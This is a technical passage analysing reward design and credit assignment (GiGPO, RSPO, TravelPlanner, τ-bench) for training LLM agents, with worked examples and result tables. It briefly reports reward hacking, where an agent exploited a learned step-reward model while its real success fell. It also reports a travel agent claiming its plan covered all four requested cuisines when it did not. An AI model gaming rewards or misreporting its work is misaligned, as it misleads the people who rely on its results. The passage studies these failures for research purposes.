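A developer can also improve credit assignment without adding any rewards. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced GiGPO, which gives each turn its own advantage without a critic, a judge or a list of subgoals. It makes use of the fact that several attempts at a task often pass through the same state, such as the same page of search results. Training goes as follows:

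1. The agent makes eight attempts at the same task, from the same starting state.
2. The trainer computes one advantage for each rollout from its total reward, as in GRPO.
3. It finds states that occur more than once, whether in different rollouts or within one, and collects the actions that the agent took there.
4. For each of these actions, it adds up the rewards from that turn onwards, multiplied by 0.95 for each turn of delay.
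5. It subtracts the average of these sums for that state, which gives the action's step advantage, and adds this to the rollout's advantage.

The trainer can also divide by the standard deviation at both levels, as in GRPO. The example below leaves this out and uses four rollouts instead of eight.

Suppose an agent is shopping for a shirt. The first item on the results page is the right one, and buying it earns a reward of 1. In rollout A, the agent opens the second item, goes back to the results, opens the first item and buys it. In B, it opens the first item and buys it. In C, it moves on to the next page and never finds the shirt. In D, it opens the second item and buys it by mistake.

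| Action on the results page | Discounted later reward | Step advantage | Rollout advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: opens second item | 0.86 | +0.31 | +0.50 | +0.81 |
| A: opens first item | 0.95 | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.90 |
| B: opens first item | 0.95 | +0.40 | +0.50 | +0.90 |
| C: goes to next page | 0 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −1.05 |
| D: opens second item | 0 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −1.05 |

The average later reward on this page is 0.55. Rollout A opens the wrong item three turns before it gets its reward, so the later reward for that click is 0.95³, or 0.86. The click on the right item comes one turn before the purchase, so its later reward is 0.95.

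The wrong click in A still gets a large positive advantage, because the agent recovered and only the discount counts against the click. Most of the correction comes from rollout D, where the same click led to a failure. Averaged over A and D, opening the second item gets −0.12, while opening the first item gets +0.90. The rollout advantages alone would give 0 and +0.50, so the step advantages double the gap between the two choices.

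GiGPO adds no information beyond the outcome, so if all the rollouts fail, every step advantage is 0, as in GRPO. If they all succeed, the agent can still learn to prefer quicker routes, which it can't with GRPO. However, Feng and colleagues gave every method they tested a penalty of 0.1 for each invalid action and a reward of 10 for success, so a group of failures could still teach the agent to avoid invalid actions.

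They tested GiGPO on two benchmarks. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in text form, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine, with up to 50 steps. WebShop is a simulated shop with more than a million products and a limit of 15 steps. The team behind *RSPO* later repeated these experiments with the same code base. Both groups averaged over three training runs, with these success rates:

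| Benchmark and model size | GRPO, Feng and colleagues | GiGPO, Feng and colleagues | GRPO, *RSPO* | GiGPO, *RSPO* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion | 72.8% | 86.7% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 77.6% | 90.8% | 78.4% | 92.4% |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion | 56.8% | 67.4% | 65.1% | 67.4% |
| WebShop, 7 billion | 66.1% | 75.2% | 68.5% | 75.3% |

The ALFWorld improvement of 13 to 20 points held up in the repetition. On WebShop, the smaller model's gain fell from 10.6 points to 2.3 because GRPO did much better the second time. That 2.3-point gain is well within the noise, since the standard deviation between runs was 6 to 8 points. ALFWorld's larger, steadier gains fit the idea that step credit matters more over long horizons, though its rooms and cupboards may also give agents more chances to return to the same state. *RSPO* used the better GiGPO variant for each benchmark,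 which divides by the standard deviation on ALFWorld but not on WebShop. The table shows the same variants for Feng and colleagues. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) also uses these benchmarks and eight rollouts per task, but it trains for 250 updates instead of 150, so its success rates aren't directly comparable.

In ALFWorld, the extra calculations added 0.54 seconds to a training step of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. They are useful only if states repeat. Throughout training in ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states occurred at least twice. Early on, many repeats came from agents going in loops. Towards the end, most states occurred six to eight times because all eight rollouts were following similar routes.

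Feng and colleagues acknowledge that repeated states can be hard to detect in more complex environments. An airline customer rarely phrases a request the same way twice, so a trainer that compares conversations word for word would find almost no matches after the opening. GiGPO would then give the same advantages as GRPO. Looser matching can wrongly group different states together. If the trainer compares only the current page, it may treat two agents as being in the same state when one has already learned from an earlier page which item is right. It would then credit that agent's click for knowledge the agent already had.

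### The process reward inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller argued in 2025 that GRPO with only an outcome reward already contains a process reward. In the earlier group of four rollouts, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, GRPO gives the success +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Suppose the first two rollouts begin with identical text, a search for flights, and the last two both begin with a question to the customer.

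The tokens of the flight search appear in one successful and one failed rollout, so training pushes them up by 1.73 and down by 0.58, an average of +0.58. The tokens of the question appear only in failures and get −0.58. A developer could get the same numbers from a process reward model that scores each opening by the average outcome of the rollouts containing it. The search would score 0.5 and the question 0. Subtracting the group mean of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.433 gives +0.58 and −0.58.

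This equivalence depends on three assumptions. First, the rollouts must share the same tokens from the beginning, because a token's probability depends on everything before it. If they differ from the first token, each stretch of text belongs to a single rollout, and its "process reward" is that rollout's outcome. Second, each token must have the same weight in the update, which fails if the trainer averages over the length of each rollout. Third, the policy must not yet have moved far enough for clipping to remove some of the terms.

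Even when the assumptions hold, the hidden process reward is rough. With eight rollouts, it estimates the value of an opening from at most eight results, and from fewer each time the rollouts diverge. An opening that occurs in six rollouts contributes to the update six times, so common openings have more influence than rare ones. After about 20 turns, hardly any two rollouts of a language-model agent have identical text, so most of a long task gets no step-level comparison. GiGPO extends the comparison to those later turns by requiring only that the current state match, not the entire history.

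### Learned step rewards

When states don't repeat, a model can estimate from the outcomes which steps were good. Liu and colleagues' method of implicit step rewards, from 2026, trains a second language model to favour the better of two rollouts. It then compares the probability that this model gives each action with the probability under the earlier policy:

step reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the earlier policy)

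Here β is a constant that sets the scale. An action that training on the preferences has made twice as likely gets a reward of β × 0.69, and one that it has made half as likely gets −β × 0.69. Nobody has to label steps or define subgoals, and the method can score an action in a state that occurs only once. GiGPO needs repeated states but uses the rewards the agent actually received, whereas implicit rewards are a model's estimates and can be wrong about unfamiliar behaviour.

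*RSPO* trains a reward model to score each step between −1 and 1 so that the scores add up to the rollout's final reward. This resembles the least-squares method that Jia and colleagues analysed. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop with GRPO, using only the sum of these scores as the reward. Its success rate rose at first and then fell, while its average score from the reward model kept rising. The agent had found behaviour that the reward model overrated, so training the reward model on real outcomes had not prevented reward hacking.

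*RSPO*, short for Reward-Swap Policy Optimization, therefore uses the step rewards only to find new rollouts. It repeats a cycle:

1. A copy of the agent trains on the step rewards for three updates.
2. The copy attempts more tasks, and the trainer replaces the step rewards of these rollouts with their real outcomes.
3. The original agent trains for three updates on outcome rewards. Seven-eighths of its data are its own rollouts, and one-eighth are the copy's highest-scoring ones.

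A mistake in the step rewards can lead the copy to try useless actions, but it can't make those attempts count as successes. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method raised GRPO's success rate from 69.0% to 74.7% on ALFWorld and from 65.1% to 70.6% on WebShop. Added to GiGPO, it raised the success rate from 88.8% to 90.4% on ALFWorld and from 67.4% to 75.3% on WebShop. Most gains were smaller with the 7-billion-parameter model, which the researchers attributed to that model's ability to find varied solutions without help.

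*RSPO* uses more computation than the methods it is compared with, because the copy's training and additional rollouts don't count towards the 150 updates that each method received. In a control experiment on WebShop, the copy trained on outcome rewards instead, with the rest of the cycle unchanged. Success was 64.1%, no better than plain GRPO, which suggests that the improvement came from the different behaviour that the step rewards encouraged rather than the extra computation. The agent also returned to the same states less often, with 623 repeated states in the last part of training, compared with 1,167 under GRPO.

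However, the copy can't be trained on the step rewards for long. In a separate set of WebShop runs, GRPO reached 61.7% and *RSPO* reached 66.4% with three updates per phase. With five or ten updates, *RSPO* fell to 61.7%, which the researchers see as a possible sign of reward hacking by the copy. The step rewards also need to be accurate. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to them lowered success to 64.1%, and noise of 0.3 lowered it to 60.9%. The researchers call the second drop moderate, but it removed the whole advantage over training on the outcome alone.

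## Travel-planning agents: four rewards on three model sizes

Travel plans are well suited to testing partial credit because a program can check each one against many separate rules. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark from 2024, a typical task is to plan a three-day trip for two from New York to Charleston on a budget of $1,600. The agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and sights in a database and writes a day-by-day itinerary. Wu and colleagues used the benchmark to compare four rewards on models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and concluded that the best reward depends on model size.

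All four rewards come once, after the agent has written the itinerary, so "dense" refers only to partial credit here.

### The task and the training

The agent has six tools. One lists the cities in a state, another gives the travel time and cost between two cities by road, and the other four search for flights, accommodation, restaurants and attractions. An itinerary succeeds only if it passes two sets of rules:

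- Eight commonsense rules apply to every trip, although the request doesn't mention them. For example, every hotel must exist in the database, no restaurant may appear twice, and each stay must meet the hotel's minimum number of nights.
- Up to five hard constraints come from the request: the budget, house rules such as allowing smoking, the type of room, the cuisines and the means of transport.

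A separate language model converts the itinerary into a fixed format, and a program then checks it against the rules. An itinerary can pass every check and still be inconvenient. One that passed has a flight listed under "Morning/Afternoon" even though it leaves at 22:51 and lands after midnight.

Wu and colleagues used 1,198 rollouts for supervised fine-tuning. The rollouts average 9.2 tool calls and 10,300 tokens, so these tasks are shorter than many others used to train agents. The model that produced the rollouts succeeded on only about 21% of the benchmark's validation requests, which left plenty of room for reinforcement learning to improve on it.

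For that stage, the researchers used 1,000 other requests, 40% of them easy, 30% medium and 30% hard. An easy request is usually for one traveller and sets only a budget. A hard one might ask for a week in three cities, without flights, in rooms where smoking is allowed. The agent made eight attempts at each request, and training went through the set five times, in about 155 updates. An attempt with a formatting error earned 0 under every reward.

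### One itinerary under four rewards

The rewards combine five scores. Each of the two sets of rules has a micro score, which is the share of its rules that the itinerary passes, and a macro score, which is 1 if the itinerary passes them all and 0 otherwise. The fifth score, success, is 1 if both macro scores are 1.

- SUM adds all five scores, for a maximum of 5.
- MACRO adds the two macro scores and the success score, for a maximum of 3.
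- SUCCESS is the success score alone, which makes it an outcome reward.
- CURRICULUM uses SUM for the first two passes through the training requests, MACRO for the next two and SUCCESS for the last.

Wu and colleagues took the idea of stages from *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), whose densest reward adds the same five scores with equal weights. A developer could also fade out the added rewards instead of switching between passes.

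One of the trained agents planned the Charleston trip. The travellers wanted a room that allowed smoking and was not shared, as well as French, Mediterranean, Mexican and Chinese food. The agent's plan cost $1,352 and met three of the four hard constraints. It failed the cuisine constraint because none of its restaurants served Chinese food, although the agent wrote that it had covered all four cuisines. If the plan passed all the commonsense rules, its SUM reward is 1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0 + 0 = 2.75.

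The table compares this plan with three invented ones. The number in brackets is the advantage each plan would get if GRPO compared the four as a group.

| Itinerary | SUM | MACRO | SUCCESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every rule | 5 (+1.52) | 3 (+1.63) | 1 (+1.73) |
| Lacks only Chinese food | 2.75 (+0.17) | 1 (0) | 0 (−0.58) |
| Lacks Chinese food and repeats a restaurant | 1.625 (−0.51) | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.58) |
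| Passes half the commonsense rules and no hard constraints | 0.5 (−1.18) | 0 (−0.82) | 0 (−0.58) |

Under CURRICULUM, the Charleston plan would earn 2.75 early in training, 1 later and 0 in the final pass. SUM makes the plan slightly more likely, while SUCCESS discourages it as strongly as it does the worst plan in the group.

SUM still puts most of its weight on complete compliance. Adding a Chinese restaurant would raise the plan's reward by 2.25, but only 0.25 of that is for meeting the missing constraint. The other 2 points come from meeting all the hard constraints and from overall success. SUM also gives no partial credit within a constraint. The cuisines form one constraint, so a plan that covers three of the four earns no more for it than a plan that covers none.

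Zhu and colleagues write that their dense, intermediate and sparse rewards all have the same optimal policy. This is true in that a perfect agent gets the maximum under each of them. But the rewards do not use potential-based shaping, so the denser ones can give one imperfect agent a higher score than another that completes more tasks.

### Success by model size

Wu and colleagues tested the trained agents on 1,000 new requests. These are the success rates, in percent:

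| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 | 12.9 |
| SUM | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 | 47.6 |
| MACRO | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 | 45.7 |
| SUCCESS | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 | 47.1 |
| CURRICULUM | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 | 47.3 |

CURRICULUM did best with the two smaller models, and SUM did best with the largest. Wu and colleagues explain that small models have trouble assigning credit over a long task and need guidance in stages, while the 7-billion-parameter model can use detailed feedback directly. They also conclude that an outcome reward is not enough for long tasks, because SUCCESS was never the best of the four.

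Most of the differences are too small to support these conclusions. With 1,000 test requests, the standard error is about 1.5 points for each success rate and about 2.2 points for the difference between two, so a difference below about 4 points could be due to chance. The best reward led the runner-up by 1.1, 1.7 and 1.9 points at the three model sizes. The only gaps in the table above 4 points are CURRICULUM's lead over MACRO with the smallest model and SUM's lead over CURRICULUM with the largest.

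SUCCESS did not come first at any model size, but this is also weak evidence against it. If all four rewards were equally good, each would still have a 42% chance of never coming first in three comparisons. SUCCESS came second twice, and its average is within half a point of SUM's.

Differences between training runs add more uncertainty. Wu and colleagues report one result for each reward and model size, and don't estimate how much it would vary if they repeated the training. They also chose which version of each model to test by its success rate on 180 validation requests, which has a standard error of about 4 points.

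Partial credit had a clearer effect on the commonsense rules. The share of plans that passed all eight was higher under SUM than under SUCCESS at every size: 71.6% against 68.2% for the smallest model, 82.5% against 76.1% for the middle one and 87.4% against 78.3% for the largest. Overall success changed by only −0.7, +0.4 and +1.9 points. Much of the improvement therefore came from plans that passed the commonsense rules but still broke at least one of the traveller's constraints.

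Another failed plan contains a mistake that a reward at the end does little to locate. Two travellers wanted to visit Michigan and stay in private rooms that allowed parties. The agent chose a city and found no suitable accommodation there. Instead of trying another city, it booked a room that broke the constraints. SUM would still give the plan credit for the rules it passed, and the plan's single advantage would apply equally to the choice of city and to the restaurant searches that followed. Wu and colleagues suggest rewarding individual steps as future work.

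### Task difficulty and exploration

The choice of training tasks mattered far more than the choice of reward. Under CURRICULUM, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% with the usual mixture of requests, 45.3% with only easy ones and 25.9% with only hard ones. Wu and colleagues attribute the last result to the agent rarely succeeding on hard requests. CURRICULUM gives partial credit for the first four of its five passes, so the agent still received reward during most of its training, but this didn't make up for the lack of easier tasks.

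For the smallest model, the training algorithm also mattered more than the reward. Wu and colleagues kept the MACRO reward but replaced GRPO with two methods that change how the agent explores. Success rose from 30.1% with GRPO to 36.9% with DAPO, which discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward, and to 37.5% with ARPO, which branches off extra attempts where the model is uncertain. Both methods scored higher than GRPO did with any of the four rewards, but neither helped the larger models. The smallest model may therefore have needed exploration more than a staged reward. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explore More, Drift Less* that larger groups remove the need for a staged reward.

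### Repeated runs with larger models

Zhu and colleagues had already compared the same kinds of reward on TravelPlanner, using models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They trained each model five times under each reward, for 500 updates with GRPO and groups of eight. Their training set had only 180 requests, and they used no example rollouts before reinforcement learning. The agent earned 0 if it did not write its itinerary in a fixed format. The table gives average success rates in percent.

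| Reward | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Dense, as in SUM | 39.9 | 42.3 |
| Intermediate, as in MACRO | 13.3 | 44.1 |
| Outcome only | 0.0 | 44.3 |
| Staged | 27.1 | 47.0 |

The smaller model depended heavily on partial credit. All five of its runs collapsed under the outcome reward, and three of five collapsed under the intermediate reward. For the larger model, the differences between rewards were not statistically significant.

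This is weaker evidence than it first appears that small models need denser rewards. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the experiment by Wu and colleagues is less than a fifth the size of the model that collapsed, yet it reached 33.8% with an outcome reward alone, probably because fine-tuning had given it some successes to learn from. With a success rate of 6.9%, up to 44% of its groups of eight would contain both a success and a failure. The 32-billion-parameter model started at 0.6%, which would give up to 5% of such mixed groups, and the 8-billion-parameter model started at 0.0%, which would give almost none.

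A model's success rate before training may therefore matter more than its size. However, the two teams used different generations of the Qwen models, numbers of training requests and output formats, which confounds the comparison. A direct test would train models of the same size that start with different success rates.

The staged reward averaged 27.1% with the 8-billion-parameter model, below the dense reward's 39.9%, but came first with the 32-billion-parameter model. Wu and colleagues found the opposite pattern. One possible cause is that Zhu and colleagues gave the smaller model only 100 of its 500 updates under the dense reward before moving to the next stage. The model may not have been ready, given how often it collapsed under the intermediate reward alone.

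These repeated runs show how uncertain the result of a single run can be. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the 95% confidence intervals around the five-run averages extend 7 to 14 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of at least 5 points between runs. In one long run, success fell from 44% to 26% and then rose to 51%. If Wu and colleagues' runs varied as much, even the 5.8-point gap between SUM and CURRICULUM could be due to chance. Fine-tuning may have made their runs steadier, but without repetitions we can't tell.

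### Transfer to question answering

Wu and colleagues also tested whether training on travel plans affected other abilities. The agents, with no further training, used a Wikipedia search tool to answer questions from seven collections. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.6 | 13.4 | 18.1 |
| Fine-tuning only | 11.5 | 30.7 | 41.9 |
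| SUM | 24.3 | 31.6 | 36.7 |
| MACRO | 25.6 | 34.2 | 42.9 |
| SUCCESS | 21.8 | 31.6 | 38.7 |
| CURRICULUM | 16.9 | 35.0 | 41.1 |

With the largest model, SUM produced the best travel planner but lowered accuracy on these questions by 5.2 points compared with fine-tuning alone. Wu and colleagues call this an "alignment tax" and say that overly dense rewards made the model overfit to TravelPlanner. They recommend MACRO as a compromise, but the model they released was trained with SUM, according to its Hugging Face model card, *Agent-STAR-RL-7B*.

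Density alone can't explain why SUM lowered the largest model's accuracy. SUCCESS, the sparsest reward, also lowered it, by 3.2 points, while MACRO, which is denser than SUCCESS but sparser than SUM, raised it by 1.0. CURRICULUM, which used SUM for two of its five passes, lowered it by only 0.8. SUM improved the smaller models' accuracy, by 12.8 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.9 at 3 billion.

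The smaller models also had less accuracy to lose. After fine-tuning, the smallest answered only 11.5% of the questions correctly, with answers in the wrong format counted as failures. Training on travel plans may have helped simply by teaching it to call tools and finish in the required form. The largest model already did much better on the questions, so a shift towards travel planning could reduce its accuracy more. Every reward was also specific to travel, and no run had a KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether adding one would preserve accuracy.

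Much of the measured loss comes from Bamboogle, a collection of only 125 questions that counts for a seventh of the average. The largest model's accuracy on Bamboogle fell from 53.6% to 37.6% under SUM and to 41.6% under SUCCESS. Without Bamboogle, the average loss falls to 3.3 points for SUM and 1.7 for SUCCESS. SUM still lowered accuracy on all seven collections, so the decline in that particular model is probably real. It is unknown whether another run with the same reward would produce as large a decline.

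Transfer also changed with the number of training requests. Wu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model under CURRICULUM with 2,000 requests instead of 1,000, keeping the number of updates equal. Success at travel planning rose slightly, from 49.9% to 50.8%, but accuracy on the questions fell from 35.0% to 32.2%. That drop is almost as large as the gap between the best and worst of the four rewards at this model size.

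Zhu and colleagues found little loss of performance after much longer training with their densest reward. They tested their models on scheduling and trip planning, on following instructions over several messages, and on the retail tasks of τ-bench. After 2,000 updates, both models had improved on most measures. After 3,000, the 8-billion-parameter model's success on the retail tasks had risen from 9.5% to 15.1%, though it had become slightly worse at planning trips and scheduling calendars from information in the prompt. These changes are measured from the original models. Wu and colleagues' largest model also scored higher after training with SUM than the original model had, 36.7% compared with 18.1%, because SUM reversed only part of the gain from fine-tuning.

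## Airline service agents: rewards for each tool call

Rewards for individual tool calls can, at least in principle, separate good steps from bad ones, which Wu and colleagues' rewards for finished travel plans couldn't do. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) tried such rewards on the simulated airline of τ-bench. With their first version, a 30-billion-parameter agent succeeded in 54% of test attempts, compared with 68% for a run they describe as trained on the outcome alone. They then recalibrated the rewards and reached 69.5%. The paper describes in detail how turn-level rewards can go wrong, but its experiments don't establish that the rewards caused the 14-point drop.

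### Rewards from a reference solution

Each τ-bench task comes with a reference solution, a list of correct tool calls with their arguments. Modecrua and colleagues sorted each of the agent's turns into one of seven tiers, partly by comparing the tool calls in that turn with this list.

| Tier | What the agent did | First reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Made a reference call with the right arguments | 1.0 |
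| Soft match | Called the right tool with some of the right arguments | 0.5 to 0.99 |
| Read-only | Made any other lookup, such as a flight search | 0.3 |
| State change | Made any other call that changes the database or transfers the customer to a human | 0.1 |
| Message | Wrote to the customer without calling a tool | 0 |
| Error | Made a call that failed | −0.1 |
| Duplicate | Repeated a call | −0.2 |

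A soft match earns 0.5 plus half the share of reference arguments that the agent got right. If a booking has six arguments and the agent gets only the number of bags wrong, the call earns 0.5 + 0.5 × 5/6, or about 0.92, even though the task fails.

The agent also received the usual outcome reward. It made four attempts of up to 40 turns at each task, while the language model DeepSeek-V3 simulated the customer. The researchers trained two models. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, had already had supervised fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-4B started without additional fine-tuning.

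### How a useful lookup lost credit

The training method, MT-GRPO, extends GRPO by giving each turn its own advantage:

A(turn) = sum of turn advantages from this turn onwards + outcome advantage

A turn advantage compares the turn's reward with the rewards that the other rollouts of the same task received at the same position. Suppose two of four rollouts succeed, and the agent makes a sensible flight search in one that fails:

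1. The other rollouts mostly make lookups at this point too, so the reward of 0.3 is barely above average. Over many lookups, the turn advantage averages about +0.05.
2. The rollout failed, so its outcome advantage is about −0.87. (This is the usual GRPO formula with the sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four.)
3. Ignoring later turns, the total is −0.82, so training makes the search less likely even though the designer meant to encourage it.

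Modecrua and colleagues call this advantage misalignment. They checked it for five tiers by comparing the average turn advantage with the average total.

| Tier | Turn advantage | With outcome advantage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | +1.22 | +1.22 | 0 |
| Soft match | +0.11 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Read-only | +0.05 | −0.65 | −0.70 |
| State change | +0.03 | −1.45 | −1.48 |
| Error | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |

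Soft matches, lookups and state changes switch from positive to negative. The researchers wanted this switch for state changes because they found that 98.5% of such changes occurred in failed rollouts. They don't explain why exact matches stay at +1.22, even though these calls are much more common in successful rollouts and should gain from the outcome advantage.

Misalignment is a weak explanation for why turn-level rewards would do worse than an outcome reward. In a failed rollout, the same search would get −0.82 with the added reward and −0.87 with the outcome reward alone. In a successful rollout, it would get +0.92 with the added reward. If searches are equally common in successes and failures, the positive and negative outcome advantages cancel, leaving only the +0.05 from the added reward.

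The outcome advantages of tool calls don't cancel if failed rollouts contain more calls. Suppose the agent makes four calls in each of two successes and eight in each of two failures, because it keeps retrying. Under GRPO, the calls' advantages then sum to 8 × 0.87 − 16 × 0.87, or about −7, and training discourages tool calls overall. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) derives that, for a version of GRPO that counts each rollout's reward once per turn, the total credit for tool calls in a group with both successes and failures is negative exactly when the failures contain more tool-call tokens per turn than the successes do.

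The same paper reports this imbalance in a 3-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems with a code tool. The model's accuracy first rose, then fell below that of a model trained without the tool. It kept using the tool about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed to run. One proposed fix applies when the average advantage of a group's tool-call tokens is negative. It adds the same amount to each of those tokens' advantages, so that their average becomes zero. In the example above, that amount is 0.29, which gives calls in successes an advantage of +1.16 and calls in failures −0.58. Together with two other changes, this fix raised average accuracy on six benchmarks by 3.6 points over the same training without the three changes.

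### Calibrating rewards against success

Modecrua and colleagues responded by measuring how well each tier predicted success, a method they call Iterative Reward Calibration:

1. Collect a batch of rollouts and assign every turn to a tier.
2. Calculate the correlation between a tier's presence in a rollout and the rollout's success.
3. If the correlation is too weak, set the tier's reward to 0. Otherwise, set it in proportion to the correlation.
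4. Calculate the resulting advantages and check that the average for each tier has the intended sign.
5. Repeat until all the signs are right and the turn rewards correlate well enough with success.

They found two or three repetitions sufficient. The first, on 5,952 rollouts, produced these figures:

| Tier | Successes (%) | Failures (%) | Gap (points) | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
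| Exact match | 68.4 | 1.3 | +67.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Soft match | 54.2 | 45.8 | +8.4 | 0.5 to 0.99 | unchanged |
| Read-only | 50.1 | 50.0 | +0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| State change | 1.0 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Error | 12.0 | 88.0 | −76.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

An agent has to look up a reservation to change it properly, but the gap for lookups is only 0.1 points because the agent also makes them when it fails. Giving 0.3 for each lookup therefore rewards something the agent does anyway, and could encourage it to make more lookups than it needs.

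The percentages seem to mix two definitions. The paper describes them as frequencies in successful and failed rollouts, which fits the row for exact matches. But the rows for soft matches and errors each add up to 100, as if they showed the share of those calls that came from successful and failed rollouts. The row for lookups could mean either. If it shows shares, and about 56% of rollouts succeeded, as the paper reports for training, then failed rollouts contained on average about 27% more lookups than successful ones. In that case, the outcome advantages of lookups would not cancel, and training would tend to suppress lookups.

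The new rewards don't follow the proportional rule either. Errors have the largest gap but keep a reward of −0.1, the same reward as state changes, whose gap is only 1.6 points. The researchers evidently set some values by judgement.

They also made argument matching more tolerant, so that the text "123" counts as the number 123 and the order of fields doesn't matter. They write that this removed 23.5% of false positives, but the change as described fixes false negatives, which are correct calls that the program failed to recognise.

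### The hybrid advantage

A second repair changes how the trainer combines the rewards. For turn k of a rollout with K turns, the hybrid advantage is

A = normalised(r_k + γr_(k+1) + γ²r_(k+2) + … + γ^(K−k) × outcome) + λ × outcome advantage

with γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.3. The first part adds up the later turn rewards and the outcome, discounts each by its distance, and compares the total with those of the other rollouts. The second part adds the ordinary outcome advantage at 30% of its strength.

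Suppose a customer wants to cancel one flight and book another. All four rollouts make the same lookup ten turns before the end, and this lookup earns nothing under the new rewards. A correct cancellation two turns later earns 1, and a correct booking six turns later earns another 1.

| Rollout | Discounted total | Hybrid advantage of the lookup | Outcome advantage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B: cancel and book correctly | 1.69 | +1.05 | +0.87 |
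| C: cancels correctly but never books | 0.81 | −0.55 | −0.87 |
| D: does neither | 0 | −1.55 | −0.87 |

The lookup in C loses less credit because it preceded a correct cancellation, while the one in D loses more. The discount alone wouldn't protect either lookup, and the formula helps only when turn rewards differ between better and worse failures. If no rollout earned any turn rewards, the totals would be 0.35 for each success and 0 for each failure, and normalisation would rescale them to +0.87 and −0.87. With the second part added, a lookup in a failed rollout would get −1.13, which is lower than it would get under the outcome reward alone.

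In a simulation on the 5,952 rollouts, the hybrid formula gave no tier an unintended sign. But the correlation between advantages and outcomes fell from 0.84 under MT-GRPO to 0.49, so the update depended more on accurate turn rewards.

### Test results for both models

Modecrua and colleagues tested the agents on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, with four attempts at each. GPT-4.1 played the customer. The last column shows the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts.

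| 30-billion-parameter model | Updates | Success (%) | All four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 58.0 | not given |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 480 | 54.0 | 30.0 |
| MT-GRPO, outcome reward | 60 | 68.0 | 44.0 |
| MT-GRPO, first turn-level rewards | 187 | 54.0 | 28.0 |
| Hybrid advantage | 251 | 56.5 | 32.0 |
| Recalibrated rewards | not given | 69.5 | 53.0 |

For the smaller model, the paper also reports the learning rate, which sets how far an update moves the model, and the KL penalty weight for each run.

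| 4-billion-parameter model | Learning rate (millionths) | KL weight | Updates | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | – | 0 | 63.8 |
| Outcome reward | 2 | 0.05 | 60 | 64.6 |
| First turn-level rewards | 1.5 | 0.04 | 116 | 57.3 |
| Recalibrated rewards | 0.5 | 0.2 | 180 | 59.1 to 66.7 |
| Recalibrated, higher learning rate | 2 | 0.05 | 60 | 62.0 |
| Recalibrated, better matching and new prompt | 2 | 0.05 | 430 | 68.0 |

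Training could greatly change the agent's behaviour. In one task, a customer flatters the agent while asking it to cancel two reservations and change a third. Before training, the agent took 56 turns, repeatedly summarised its findings and then tried to cancel the wrong reservation. After training, it finished in 28 turns and made both reference calls correctly.

### Testing the 14-point drop

The runs that scored 68.0% and 54.0% differed in more than the reward. The outcome-reward run used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, while the turn-level run used 1 × 10⁻⁶ and lasted three times as many updates. The researchers attribute 70% of the gap to the learning rate, 25% to where the training signal was applied and 5% to misalignment. By that estimate, the reward design accounts for about 4 points and misalignment for less than 1. The researchers don't report an experiment that separates the three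 causes.

The table for the larger model contains another 14-point gap, between two runs with an outcome reward, one of which scored 54.0% and the other 68.0%. Without turn rewards, every turn advantage in MT-GRPO is 0 and the formula reduces to GRPO, so the two algorithms should be identical. The choice of algorithm therefore should not matter here, although it changed the effect of reward density in the text games that Wang and Ammanabrolu studied. If different settings, training lengths or chance can produce a gap that large with the same reward, they can also explain the gap between rewards.

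The "outcome reward" in the better run may also have included turn rewards. Modecrua and colleagues report that 27.5% of that run's turns produced no training signal because all rollouts in the group had the same reward at that position. Of the signal from the other turns, 86.4% came from turns where some rollouts made a reference call and others didn't. With the first turn-level rewards, only 11.0% of turns produced no signal, but 26.5% of the signal went to lookups and to state changes outside the reference solution. The researchers conclude that the sparse reward helped by concentrating training on the decisive calls.

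An outcome reward can't do this, because every turn in a rollout shares one advantage, so either all the turns in a group are dead or none are. The figures would make sense if the "sparse" run also rewarded exact and soft matches. The experiment would then have compared two dense rewards, one for reference calls and one for every kind of call. The paper's table labels the same setting "outcome only" for the smaller model, so it is unclear which reward the larger model received.

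For the 4-billion-parameter model, one pair of runs used the same learning rate, KL weight and number of updates. The model scored 64.6% with the outcome reward and 62.0% with the recalibrated rewards. The drop to 57.3% with the first turn-level rewards is harder to interpret because that score comes from update 116, while the 64.6% comes from update 60, and the researchers note that the outcome run declined significantly after update 70.

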